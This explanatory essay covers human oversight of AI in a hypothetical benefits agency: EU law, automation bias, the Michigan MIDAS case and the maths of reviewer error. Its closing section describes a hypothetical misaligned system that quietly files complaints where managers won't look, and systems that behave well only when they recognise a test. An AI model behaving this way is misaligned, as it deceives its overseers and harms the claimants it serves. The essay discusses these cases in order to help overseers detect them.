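# Why Humans Should Oversee AI: Five Reasons and the Different Oversight Each Requires

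## What human oversight of AI is and what the law asks of it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means appointing people to watch what an AI system does and giving them the power to step in. European law requires it for many consequential uses of AI, and companies and AI developers promise it elsewhere. Its supporters give five main reasons. People can catch the system's errors. They can notice misalignment, where the system pursues aims its developers or users never intended. Oversight can give the public someone to hold accountable when a decision does harm. It can secure democratic legitimacy, which gives a decision-maker the right to decide for others. It can also preserve the skills of people who would otherwise forget how to do the work.

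Very different arrangements could pass for human oversight of AI. Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide 100,000 claims a year, and a minister tells its managers to add human oversight. The managers could hire caseworkers to approve every decision. At ten minutes a claim, this would take nearly 17,000 hours a year, or about ten full-time staff; at two minutes a claim, it would take two. They could instead hire one auditor to spend an hour on each of 1,000 randomly chosen files, hire an engineer to read the system's logs, or convene a panel of claimants.

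The minister's instruction leaves the managers to decide what to show the person they hire and when to stop the checks. A caseworker might see the claim alongside the AI's answer, or the claim alone first, to form a view before seeing the answer. An auditor might need error rates broken down by age or nationality, which no single file contains. The agency might drop the checks once the system makes fewer mistakes than its caseworkers did, or keep them for as long as it pays benefits.

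### A working definition

In 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work out what "human oversight" should mean. The resulting paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it.

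Oversight under that definition is "deliberate", so someone must assign the role, train the person for it and give it a place in the organisation. A clerk who happens to notice an odd refusal doesn't qualify. The work may also be "distributed", with an operator watching single outputs, a domain expert taking borderline cases and a developer studying the system's behaviour over months. To intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise trouble and enough control to act on it. Interventions range from correcting one output to retraining the whole system.

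Gaube and colleagues separate the people who do a task with an AI from the people who oversee it. In their hospital example, an AI tool flags possible bleeding in head scans and a radiologist uses the flags to make a diagnosis. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits those diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy. The distinction isn't sharp, because they also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as an overseer working in real time.

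The definition includes a purpose, because Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. People can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. This standard doesn't measure success for someone who wants oversight for the sake of legitimacy. The rest of the definition, deliberate monitoring by people with the power to intervene, applies whatever the purpose, so it is the more useful sense of the term while the purpose is in dispute.

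The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices data protection within the EU's own institutions, uses a narrower definition. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight because the operator can still act before an output takes effect, so its approach suits the caseworker better than the auditor.

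### Approving, monitoring and auditing

Engineers and lawyers often talk loosely of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes distinguishing the two more clearly by asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision can be made without their contribution, and on the loop if the decision goes ahead by default but they could have stopped or changed it.

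At the agency, a caseworker who must sign off each claim acts as a gate. This is per-case review, in which a person approves or rejects each decision before it takes effect. A supervisor who watches decisions on a dashboard and has an hour to veto any of them acts as a switch. If both go home early, claims wait for the caseworker's approval, while decisions on the supervisor's dashboard go out to claimants unchecked.

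An auditor who reads last week's logs is too late to intervene in those decisions as they happen, but can still change the system before it makes next week's. For Baum and Laux, the distinction depends on whether the person can act before the output takes effect, not on how many hours pass. If the agency held its decisions until a Friday review, the reviewer would still count as overseeing them in time. Baum and Laux also describe a form of oversight in which people set limits in advance and revise them after seeing how the system behaves. For instance, the agency could forbid the system to refuse any claim from a household with children.

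Legal scholars also distinguish first-degree from second-degree oversight. First-degree overseers can influence the initial decision, like a judge who reads an algorithm's risk score before sentencing. Second-degree overseers correct decisions afterwards, by hearing appeals or inspecting logs. People influence even a fully automated system's decisions, since somebody chose the score above which it refuses a claim. But once that threshold is set, nobody judges the individual case unless a second-degree overseer reopens it.

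### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview also lists access to essential public services. The benefits agency is therefore a standard example of high-risk use. The Act divides oversight between the provider, who develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it.

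Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to do the following:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
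- stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation
- halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers in only one situation, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

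As deployer, the agency must appoint overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as the European Commission's *Article 26* page puts it, and support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, keep its logs for at least six months and tell claimants that the system is involved in decisions about them. Article 26 otherwise leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

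Neither article specifies a caseload or qualification for overseers, or the share of errors they must catch. Technical standards were meant to supply much of the missing detail, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated that month. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

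Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were delayed. The duties would otherwise have applied to Annex III systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including benefits, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agency whose system is already running before December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design.

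The amendments changed the dates but not the wording of the oversight duties. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, lists the changes on its *Digital Omnibus on AI* page, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 is among them. Lawmakers did soften Article 4, which covers the AI literacy of staff in general. Employers must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent has not changed.

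### What data protection law requires

The agency cannot wait until 2027 or 2030, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing someone's benefits plainly does. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, decisions made with the person's explicit consent, and decisions authorised by a law that provides suitable safeguards. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. A public agency would more likely need an authorising law or, without one, a person involved in every decision.

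Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as calling for a gate, whereas they take Article 14 of the AI Act to require a corrective overseer who is able to intervene. One caseworker could hold both roles and perform only one of them properly. Leaving the last step to a person is also not always enough to keep a decision from counting as automated. In its ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though a lender makes the final choice about the loan.

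Article 22's wording may still change. EU governments agreed their position on a separate package of data protection amendments on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next step was negotiation with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it, is a problem for both laws. The EDPS explains that people trust a system's apparent expertise, especially when the data are specialised and they feel unqualified to disagree. A recommendation also frames the choice before they start thinking about it. Some operators fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their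 accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced radiologists were affected too.

Automation bias can turn human approval into a formality. Police officers in Durham, England, had the final say on whether to send suspects to a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed an algorithm's risk score. The EDPS regards a process as automated in effect if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, though it offers this as practical advice and not as a reading of the law. European data protection authorities similarly warned in 2017 that token human involvement is not enough under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act names automation bias but only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, and whether awareness makes them better at catching errors is an empirical question.

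### Purpose before design

The gaps in the law would matter less if policymakers explained the purpose of the human oversight they require. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law governs people who take part in algorithmic decisions, found that policymakers rarely do. It argues that nobody can assess whether adding a human has worked unless that person's role is stated.

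They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator sees that algorithms do something badly, adds a person who does it well, and expects the strengths of both. But automation changes the person's job, often into one that people do poorly, such as staying alert for rare failures.

Michigan had a system much like the imaginary agency's. Its MIDAS software accused people of unemployment fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread. When people didn't reply, it began taking their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93 percent of the automated accusations were wrong, as were 44 percent of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of human review. After a class action, the state promised to involve a human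 in every fraud determination. This addresses the complaint that nobody reviewed the cases, but the state could keep its promise even if its reviewers were wrong nearly half the time.

Calls for "meaningful human control", a phrase best known from the debate on autonomous weapons, have at least five purposes, and each requires a different human role. For safety and precision, people should be involved wherever testing shows that they reduce harm, which may be far from the individual decision. For responsibility and accountability, even an arbitrary assignment of responsibility could be enough if it is clear. Morality and dignity may require a human to make the final choice, most obviously when the choice is to kill. Democratic engagement and consent involve the people whom the system affects, who need to understand it well enough to challenge it. For institutional stability, the mere appearance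 of control is sometimes enough to sustain trust, which makes this purpose less comfortable than the others.

Crootof and colleagues use a finer classification, with nine roles, and stress that one person often fills several at once. The table roughly matches both classifications to the five reasons for oversight.

| Reason for oversight | Purpose of human control | Role in Crootof and colleagues |
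|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Safety and precision | Corrective (fixing errors, bias and poor fit to a case); resilience (acting as a backstop when the system fails) |
| Detecting misalignment | None; safety comes closest | None; resilience comes closest |
| Assigning accountability | Responsibility and accountability | Accountability (allocating liability or censure) |
| Democratic legitimacy | Democratic engagement and consent; institutional stability, for perceived legitimacy only | Justificatory (giving reasons for decisions) |
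| Preserving human skill | None | None; "warm body" (preserving jobs) comes closest |
| No matching reason | Morality and dignity | Dignitary; stand-in (proving that something has been done, or representing human values); friction (slowing decisions down); interface (linking the system to its users) |

Two of the five reasons, detecting misalignment and maintaining human skill, have no proper counterpart in either classification. Both classifications deal mainly with systems that fail through mistakes, bias or breakdown. A misaligned system might perform well on every file a caseworker sees, so the search for misalignment needs its own category. Skill is missing because the benefit comes from how oversight affects the overseer rather than the decision. The "warm body" role protects people's jobs but doesn't necessarily maintain their skills.

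The most serious omission from the five reasons is dignity. Some people hold that a machine should not decide certain things about a person at all, however accurate it is and whoever answers for it. This objection overlaps with legitimacy, since both concern who may decide, but it rests on what the person affected is owed rather than on the decision-maker's authority. The friction and interface roles, in which humans slow a system down or help people use it, are easier to set aside because they usually serve some further goal.

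### Three things to decide

Each reason for oversight leads to a different choice on three design variables. One is staffing, which covers who the overseers are, how many there are, who employs them and what authority they hold. Authority is easy to neglect. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The AI Act covers staffing in outline by requiring competence, training, authority and support, but the agency could meet that requirement with two people or twenty.

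Information access is what overseers are permitted and able to see, from a single output to the system's logs, training and internal workings. A caseworker checking for errors needs the claimant's documents. Those documents would be of little use to someone looking for misalignment, who may need records of how the system behaves when nothing suggests it will be checked. Article 14 covers the system's limits and the interpretation of its output, and Article 26 requires the agency to keep logs. Neither entitles the agency's overseers to inspect how the provider trained the system.

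The sunset condition is the stated fact or decision that would allow the agency to reduce or end a form of oversight, such as a measured error rate, a vote in parliament or a date. The AI Act has no such condition. It sets out when deployers must suspend a system, and it scales oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which might justify lighter checks on a safer system. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies a result that the agency could show a regulator to justify removing its overseers.

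## Oversight to catch errors

Of the five reasons for oversight, catching errors is the easiest to test, because an agency can count the mistakes that remain with and without a reviewer. The case for it depends on people and machines failing on different cases. Software can weigh hundreds of facts and treat similar cases the same way, but it can use only the information in its data. A caseworker gets tired and misses things, but she may notice that a payslip in the file belongs to the claimant's father. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, her review corrects most of the AI's errors. Suppose the AI errs on one claim in ten and she misses one in ten of its errors. If she never changes a correct decision to a wrong one, only one claim in a hundred is still wrong after her review.

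*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists the hopes behind this argument. People may be better than AI at judging unusual cases and applying social norms, and a person and a machine may decide better together than either would alone. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes similar reasoning behind EU border checks. AI systems search air passengers' records for possible criminals, and police officers review the results before investigating anyone, partly to counter bias in the AI. Corrêa and colleagues accept that overseers may rely on a system too much, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, but the extra safeguard still seems preferable to them, at least from a regulator's point of view.

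An overseer can be less accurate than an AI system overall and still remove more mistakes than she adds. Organisations often adopt an AI system because they expect it to decide better than their experts, and then appoint the same experts to supervise it. Sceptics see an irony in this, which Sterz and colleagues also record, and question why caseworkers who make more mistakes than the system should correct it.

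### Three kinds of correction

Crootof and colleagues distinguish three things that a corrective overseer might fix. The simplest is a factual error. For example, the agency's system might read a monthly wage as a weekly one, which anyone with the payslip can correct in a few minutes.

A rule can also give the wrong answer in an unusual case, even when the software applies it as written. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. That assumption is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient should adjust the estimate. The physician needs expertise and the authority to depart from the standard answer, but also some restraint, because every case is unusual in some respect and adjusting them all would sacrifice the consistency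 that made the software attractive.

Systematic bias is much harder to see in a single file. A system may predict accurately from its data and still reproduce a disadvantage that conflicts with social values. A caseworker who reads one refusal cannot tell whether the system refuses people of one nationality twice as often as everyone else. Gaube and colleagues cite monitoring fairness between groups as an example of oversight that uses totals gathered over days or weeks. An agency that wants to catch bias therefore needs an auditor, even if caseworkers must already approve every claim.

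### The Michigan fraud findings

Crootof and colleagues cite Michigan's MIDAS software as a warning about automation without human correction. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When an employer's wage records conflicted with a claimant's, the software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded intentional fraud. It did the same for certain answers, even when claimants indicated that any false information was unintentional. The software could not judge intent. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, did not respond to a questionnaire posted to her online account, and the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

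The error rates usually quoted for MIDAS, 93 percent without a human reviewer and 44 percent with one, come from two different reviews. Michigan Building Trades reported in *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) that the state checked 22,427 findings in late 2016 and decided that 20,965, or 93 percent, were not fraud. The 44 percent comes from a fuller review that ended in August 2017, described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). That review reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 it had passed to an investigator. The like-for-like comparison is 85 percent to 44 percent, though it leaves out 4,955 cases that claimants had already resolved through appeals.

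Even this smaller gap doesn't isolate the effect of human review. The cases that reached investigators also involved contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Hearing the claimant's side may have helped as much as a second opinion did.

The agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty, so the percentages also omit everyone whom an investigator cleared. They therefore don't show what share of false alarms investigators caught. Suppose that 85 of every 100 cases sent to investigators were false alarms, the same share as among the computer's own findings. If investigators upheld all 15 genuine cases and 44 percent of the findings they upheld were wrong, they upheld about 12 false alarms and caught the other 73, or 86 percent. But if only 44 of every 100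 cases were false alarms and investigators upheld everything, the agency would have reported the same 44 percent even though investigators caught none.

According to the agency, most reversals involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

According to the figures, nearly 10,000 wrong findings survived some human involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) helps to explain why. It reports that, with about half of the staff-handled cases rechecked, 72 percent of the reversals were in cases where the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who worked for the first six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned money while claiming to be unemployed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed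 the practice. According to the court, staff could decide cases using the same logic trees as the software, so a conscientious employee who followed the procedure could repeat the software's mistake. A consultant had recommended the averaging and had also urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

Another 15 percent of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and 7.5 percent depended on information that arrived after the original decision. Reading the original file more carefully would not have caught these mistakes, because the missing facts weren't in it.

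A second check removes few mistakes if the person making it has the same file and follows the same rule as the machine. In January 2024 a judge said he would approve a settlement of roughly $20 million for more than 3,000 claimants. Their lawyer, Michael Pitt, said in Bloomberg Law's *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI* (2024) that "Artificial Intelligence is not a substitute for human judgment, period," but people had let thousands of the AI's wrong findings stand.

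### The break-even rule

The EDPS warns that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes. Three numbers determine whether it does. Let *e* be the AI's error rate. Let *s* be the catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the overseer notices and corrects. Let *f* be the false-override rate, the share of its correct outputs that the overseer replaces with wrong ones. The mistakes left after review are the ones the overseer missed plus the ones the overseer introduced:

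joint error rate = *e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only if this is lower than *e*. Subtracting *e*(1 − *s*) from both sides leaves (1 − *e*)*f* < *es*, and dividing by *ef* gives the break-even rule:

*s*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. At an error rate of 1 percent, that number is 99, so the overseer must be more than 99 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. The table applies the rule to the benefits agency's 100,000 claims a year, with a caseworker who catches half of the AI's mistakes (*s* = 0.5) and makes one correct decision in fifty wrong (*f* = 0.02).

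| AI error rate | AI's mistakes | Mistakes caught | Mistakes introduced | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 6,800 (6.8%) |
| About 3.8% | 3,846 | 1,923 | 1,923 | 3,846 (about 3.8%) |
| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 1,980 | 2,480 (2.48%) |

The caseworker is equally good at her job in every row, but she improves the less accurate system by about a third and makes the most accurate one almost two and a half times worse. She breaks even when the system's error rate is *f*/(*s* + *f*), or about 3.8 percent.

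The rule does not include the reviewer's error rate when working alone. Someone who would get 15 percent of claims wrong unaided can still improve a system that gets 10 percent wrong, as long as she catches half of its mistakes and rarely changes a correct decision to a wrong one. The sceptics' irony therefore doesn't settle whether review helps. For the same reason, caseworkers outperforming the AI would not prove that their review of its work helps.

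The reviewer's own accuracy does become decisive if the reviewer ignores the AI's answer and decides afresh. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that handing a batch of cases to such a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that batch. In the paper's test case, predicting when a river will be too warm for salmon, the formula put the break-even reviewer accuracy at about 93 percent, and the measured break-even point lay between 90 and 95 percent. The comparison has to use the cases the reviewer receives, because a model that is right 99 percent of the time overall may be right on only 70 percent of the hard cases.

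The catch rate can also fall as the AI improves. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge pairs of faces selected using four commercial face-recognition algorithms. Each volunteer saw nine pairs of different people whom an algorithm would wrongly match at some security setting, and three pairs showing the same person. The volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided. They missed 8.5 percent of the false matches at looser settings and 21 percent at stricter ones. The algorithms make fewer false matches at stricter settings, but people missed a larger share of them because the remaining pairs looked more alike to people too.

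The volunteers also accepted only 67 percent of the true matches, which makes their false-override rate 33 percent. With a catch rate of 79 percent, review would reduce the total number of mistakes only if more than about 29 percent of the algorithm's proposed matches were false. Ordinary reviewers might do better, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs and counted "not sure" as a rejection. They also showed three times as many different pairs as matching ones, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". Edakoth and colleagues nonetheless conclude that review is valuable, since even untrained people caught about four in five of the hardest false matches. Whether that is worth losing some true matches depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

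### When some mistakes cost more

Suppose that a system's only outputs are fraud accusations. An uncorrected mistake punishes an innocent person, while a false override lets a guilty one off. If the agency considers punishing the innocent ten times as bad, the required ratio of *s* to *f* is ten times smaller. In general, review reduces total harm if

*s*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e* × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)

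If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override, the same caseworker's break-even error rate falls from 3.8 percent to 0.4 percent. At an AI error rate of 1 percent, her review would still increase the number of mistakes per 100,000 accusations from 1,000 to 2,480. But total harm would fall from 10,000 units to 6,980, where one unit is the harm of a false override. If an agency instead thought a false override was ten times worse than a missed error, because it lets a guilty person off, her review would not be worthwhile until the AI's error rate reached nearly 29 percent.

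The reviewer's time also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a study of software that reads financial documents, treats checking a single field, such as an amount, as worthwhile if the chance that the field is already correct is below 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*. Here *r* is the error rate that remains after checking, *k* is the cost of the check and *L* is the loss from a mistake. If a check costs €5 and leaves 3 percent of fields wrong, a field where a mistake would lose €200 is worth checking when its chance of being correct is below 94.5 percent. If the mistake would lose only €20, the threshold drops to 72 percent. Using one threshold for every field would therefore waste time on fields where mistakes cost little or skip fields where they cost a lot.

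The threshold for review can also depend on which outcome the AI predicts. Yu and colleagues assigned a loss of 100 to missing a dangerously warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the reviewer is perfect, a "safe" prediction then needs review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 percent, but a "warm" prediction needs it only above 33 percent. The benefits agency could likewise send doubtful refusals to a caseworker more readily than doubtful approvals.

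### Measuring an overseer

Two overseers with different catch rates may be equally good at recognising mistakes, because one of them may simply override more often. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In these terms the AI's mistake is the signal, a catch is a hit and a false override is a false alarm. The theory describes an overseer with two numbers:

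- sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*s*) − *z*(*f*), which measures how well the overseer distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones
- criterion, *c* = −[*z*(*s*) + *z*(*f*)]/2, which measures how reluctant the overseer is to override

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the caseworker who catches half of all mistakes, *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.02) is −2.05, so her sensitivity is 2.05 and her criterion is 1.03. A positive criterion means she leans towards accepting the AI's answer.

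Suppose her manager tells her to be more suspicious, and her sensitivity stays the same. If she then catches 80 percent of the AI's mistakes, she also overrides 11 percent of its correct decisions, and her break-even point rises from 3.8 percent to about 12 percent. If she becomes more cautious instead and catches only 20 percent of mistakes, she overrides about 0.2 percent of correct decisions and can help even when the AI's error rate is 1 percent. At that rate, she would catch 200 mistakes in 100,000 claims and introduce about 190, so the gain is tiny. To do much better with an accurate system, she needs higher sensitivity, which might come from training, more time or better evidence.

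Sensitivity also depends on the system under review. In the face-recognition experiment, sensitivity fell from 1.81 at the loosest settings to 1.24 at the strictest. At the strictest settings, it ranged from 1.06 for one algorithm's pairs to 1.44 for another's, although the four algorithms were similarly accurate. An agency choosing between equally accurate products should therefore check which product's mistakes its staff can recognise better.

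Measuring any of this requires cases with known answers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI in software development, recommends planting faults, tracking how many the reviewer catches, and comparing the reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a fallible system isn't really reviewing it. But the override rate alone cannot distinguish catches from false overrides, so a test must also include many correct files. If the true false-override rate is 2 percent, a test with 1,000 correct files will typically give an estimate between 1 and 3 percent. If the AI's error rate is 1 percent, even a 1 percent false-override rate would mean the reviewer has to catch more than 99 percent of errors to correct more than they introduce. The planted faults should also resemble the system's real ones, since obvious faults would inflate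 the reviewer's catch rate.

### Whom to appoint, and where

To catch errors, the agency needs overseers with domain expertise, such as experienced caseworkers who know the benefit rules well enough to decide a claim unaided. It also needs to let them disagree with the software. In Michigan, the consultant proposed that examiners review the software's recommendations but get a manager's approval for any contrary decision. Requiring approval could prevent some mistaken overrides, but it would also discourage overworked examiners from correcting real errors, so the agency would have to measure both effects.

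Experts should review the cases where measurement shows that they help, which may not be all of them. In the earlier example of a system with a 1 percent error rate, reviewing all 100,000 claims left 2,480 mistakes. If 600 of the system's 1,000 mistakes fall among the 5,000 claims it is least certain about, reviewing only those claims would catch 300 mistakes and introduce 88, leaving 788. At ten minutes a claim, this would take about 830 hours a year instead of nearly 17,000. The calculation assumes that caseworkers perform as well on uncertain claims as on ordinary ones. Claims that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people, so the agency should measure *s* and *f* on the uncertain claims.

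The AI's confidence is a reasonable first guide to which cases a person should review. Sterz and colleagues describe one method, conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that has a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the decision goes through automatically, but if it has several, a person chooses among them. This has improved accuracy on some tasks, although Sterz and colleagues find the wider evidence on human oversight mixed.

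In the salmon study, sending low-confidence predictions to review cost 0.416 units a day, compared with 0.567 for a more elaborate risk model and 0.596 for a well-tuned automatic system with no reviewer. A cruder selection rule sent three-quarters of all days to review and cost 1.244, about twice as much as having no reviewer. Confidence is a poorer guide in unfamiliar conditions. When Yu and colleagues moved their model to ten other river stations, a separate safeguard flagged every case as too different from the training data and sent it to review. This gave the lowest cost at eight of them, but only on the assumption that reviewers made no mistakes and could handle any number of cases.

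Targeted review also can't measure the system's overall error rate, because it covers only the cases someone already doubts. MIDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud, so checking only doubtful cases would probably have missed its worst mistakes. An agency must also check a random sample of cases to find the mistakes a system makes with confidence.

SNAP, the American food benefits programme, has both. Each month, state administrators draw a random sample of households. State auditors then re-interview them and collect new information, which lets the federal government estimate how much each state over- or underpays. Separately, some states have experienced staff check selected cases before paying. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated different ways of selecting these cases. One ranked cases by risk using a statistical score,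 and another used AI to flag specific discrepancies in a household's documents. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining the two.

That result depends on assumptions about AI flags that no state has yet confirmed in practice. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80 percent of the mistakes visible in the documents, and that a reviewer would need five minutes per flag and correct 80 percent of the real mistakes. Checking a whole category of the file, such as earned income, was assumed to take ten minutes and succeed half the time. The advantage held across a wide range of other assumptions. But even a perfect reader of documents could not detect a job the applicant never disclosed, so there is still reason to check some high-risk cases that the AI doesn't flag.

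The benefits agency's auditor could provide the random sample. If she finds 10 mistakes in 1,000 randomly chosen files, the system's true error rate is probably between 0.5 and 1.8 percent. That is well below the caseworkers' break-even point of 3.8 percent, so if mistakes and false overrides are equally harmful, the agency has reason to start replacing universal approval with selective review.

### What the overseer should see

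An overseer looking for errors needs the original documents, because the AI's summary may contain the mistake she is supposed to find. As the Michigan reversals showed, she may also need to contact the claimant and see papers that arrive late. Some of her best chances of catching something the software missed come from facts it never had.

She also needs to know how confident the AI is and where it tends to fail. Gaube and colleagues include valid confidence estimates among the cues overseers can use, along with signs that a case differs from the system's training data. Confidence estimates are valid if, for example, about nine in ten of the claims the system rates as 90 percent certain are correct. Descriptions of known failures should be specific enough to act on. A caseworker who knows that the system misreads handwritten payslips can check them herself, but a general warning that AI can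 make mistakes doesn't tell her what to check.

Withholding the AI's answer at first may be better. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation, and that the organisation track how often the two disagree. Judging the case first protects the caseworker from automation bias, but it takes longer than checking a flag that points to one suspicious figure. An agency might reserve this method for claims where a mistake would be expensive and a random sample of routine claims, and use flags for the rest.

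The agency must also decide what happens when the caseworker and the AI disagree about a claim. If her answer always stands, her review reduces errors only if she is more accurate than the AI on those claims. She could instead check both answers against the documents, or pass the claim to a senior colleague who doesn't know which answer came from the AI.

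## Oversight to detect misalignment

A system can decide nearly every benefits claim correctly while pursuing the wrong aim, so the agency auditor's measure of how often it is wrong may not reveal this. Suppose the developer trained the software partly on complaint numbers, and it came to aim for few recorded complaints instead of correct decisions. The two aims lead to the same answer on almost every claim, because people rarely complain about correct decisions. They lead to different actions when the agency also has the software sort incoming complaints, and it starts filing some of them where no manager will look.

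An ordinary error is a failure at the task, such as misreading a payslip, whereas misalignment is a fault in the system's aim. A misaligned system may do the wrong thing very competently. For example, every claim in the auditor's sample could be correct while the complaints disappear.

### Why a low error rate is weak evidence

Ordinary errors, such as misread payslips, turn up throughout the year, so a random sample of files gives a fair estimate of how many there are. Suppose instead that the system misbehaves in only ten of its 100,000 cases a year, the ten that most affect how managers judge it. An auditor who checks 1,000 random files has about a 90 percent chance of missing all ten. Those cases add 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, even if they do more harm than all the other mistakes together.

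Misaligned systems can also fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, and each copy fails 1 percent of the time. About ten copies would be failing at any moment if the failures were independent. But if every copy has the same bad goal and the same circumstance triggers it, all 1,000 may fail at once 1 percent of the time, even though the average error rate is the same.

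Passing a test is evidence of good aims only if a misaligned system would be less likely to pass. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system is misaligned. If an aligned system would pass her test 99 percent of the time and a misaligned one 98 percent, a pass lowers her estimate only to 9.9 percent. If a misaligned system can recognise tests and always behaves well in them, no number of passes should reassure her.

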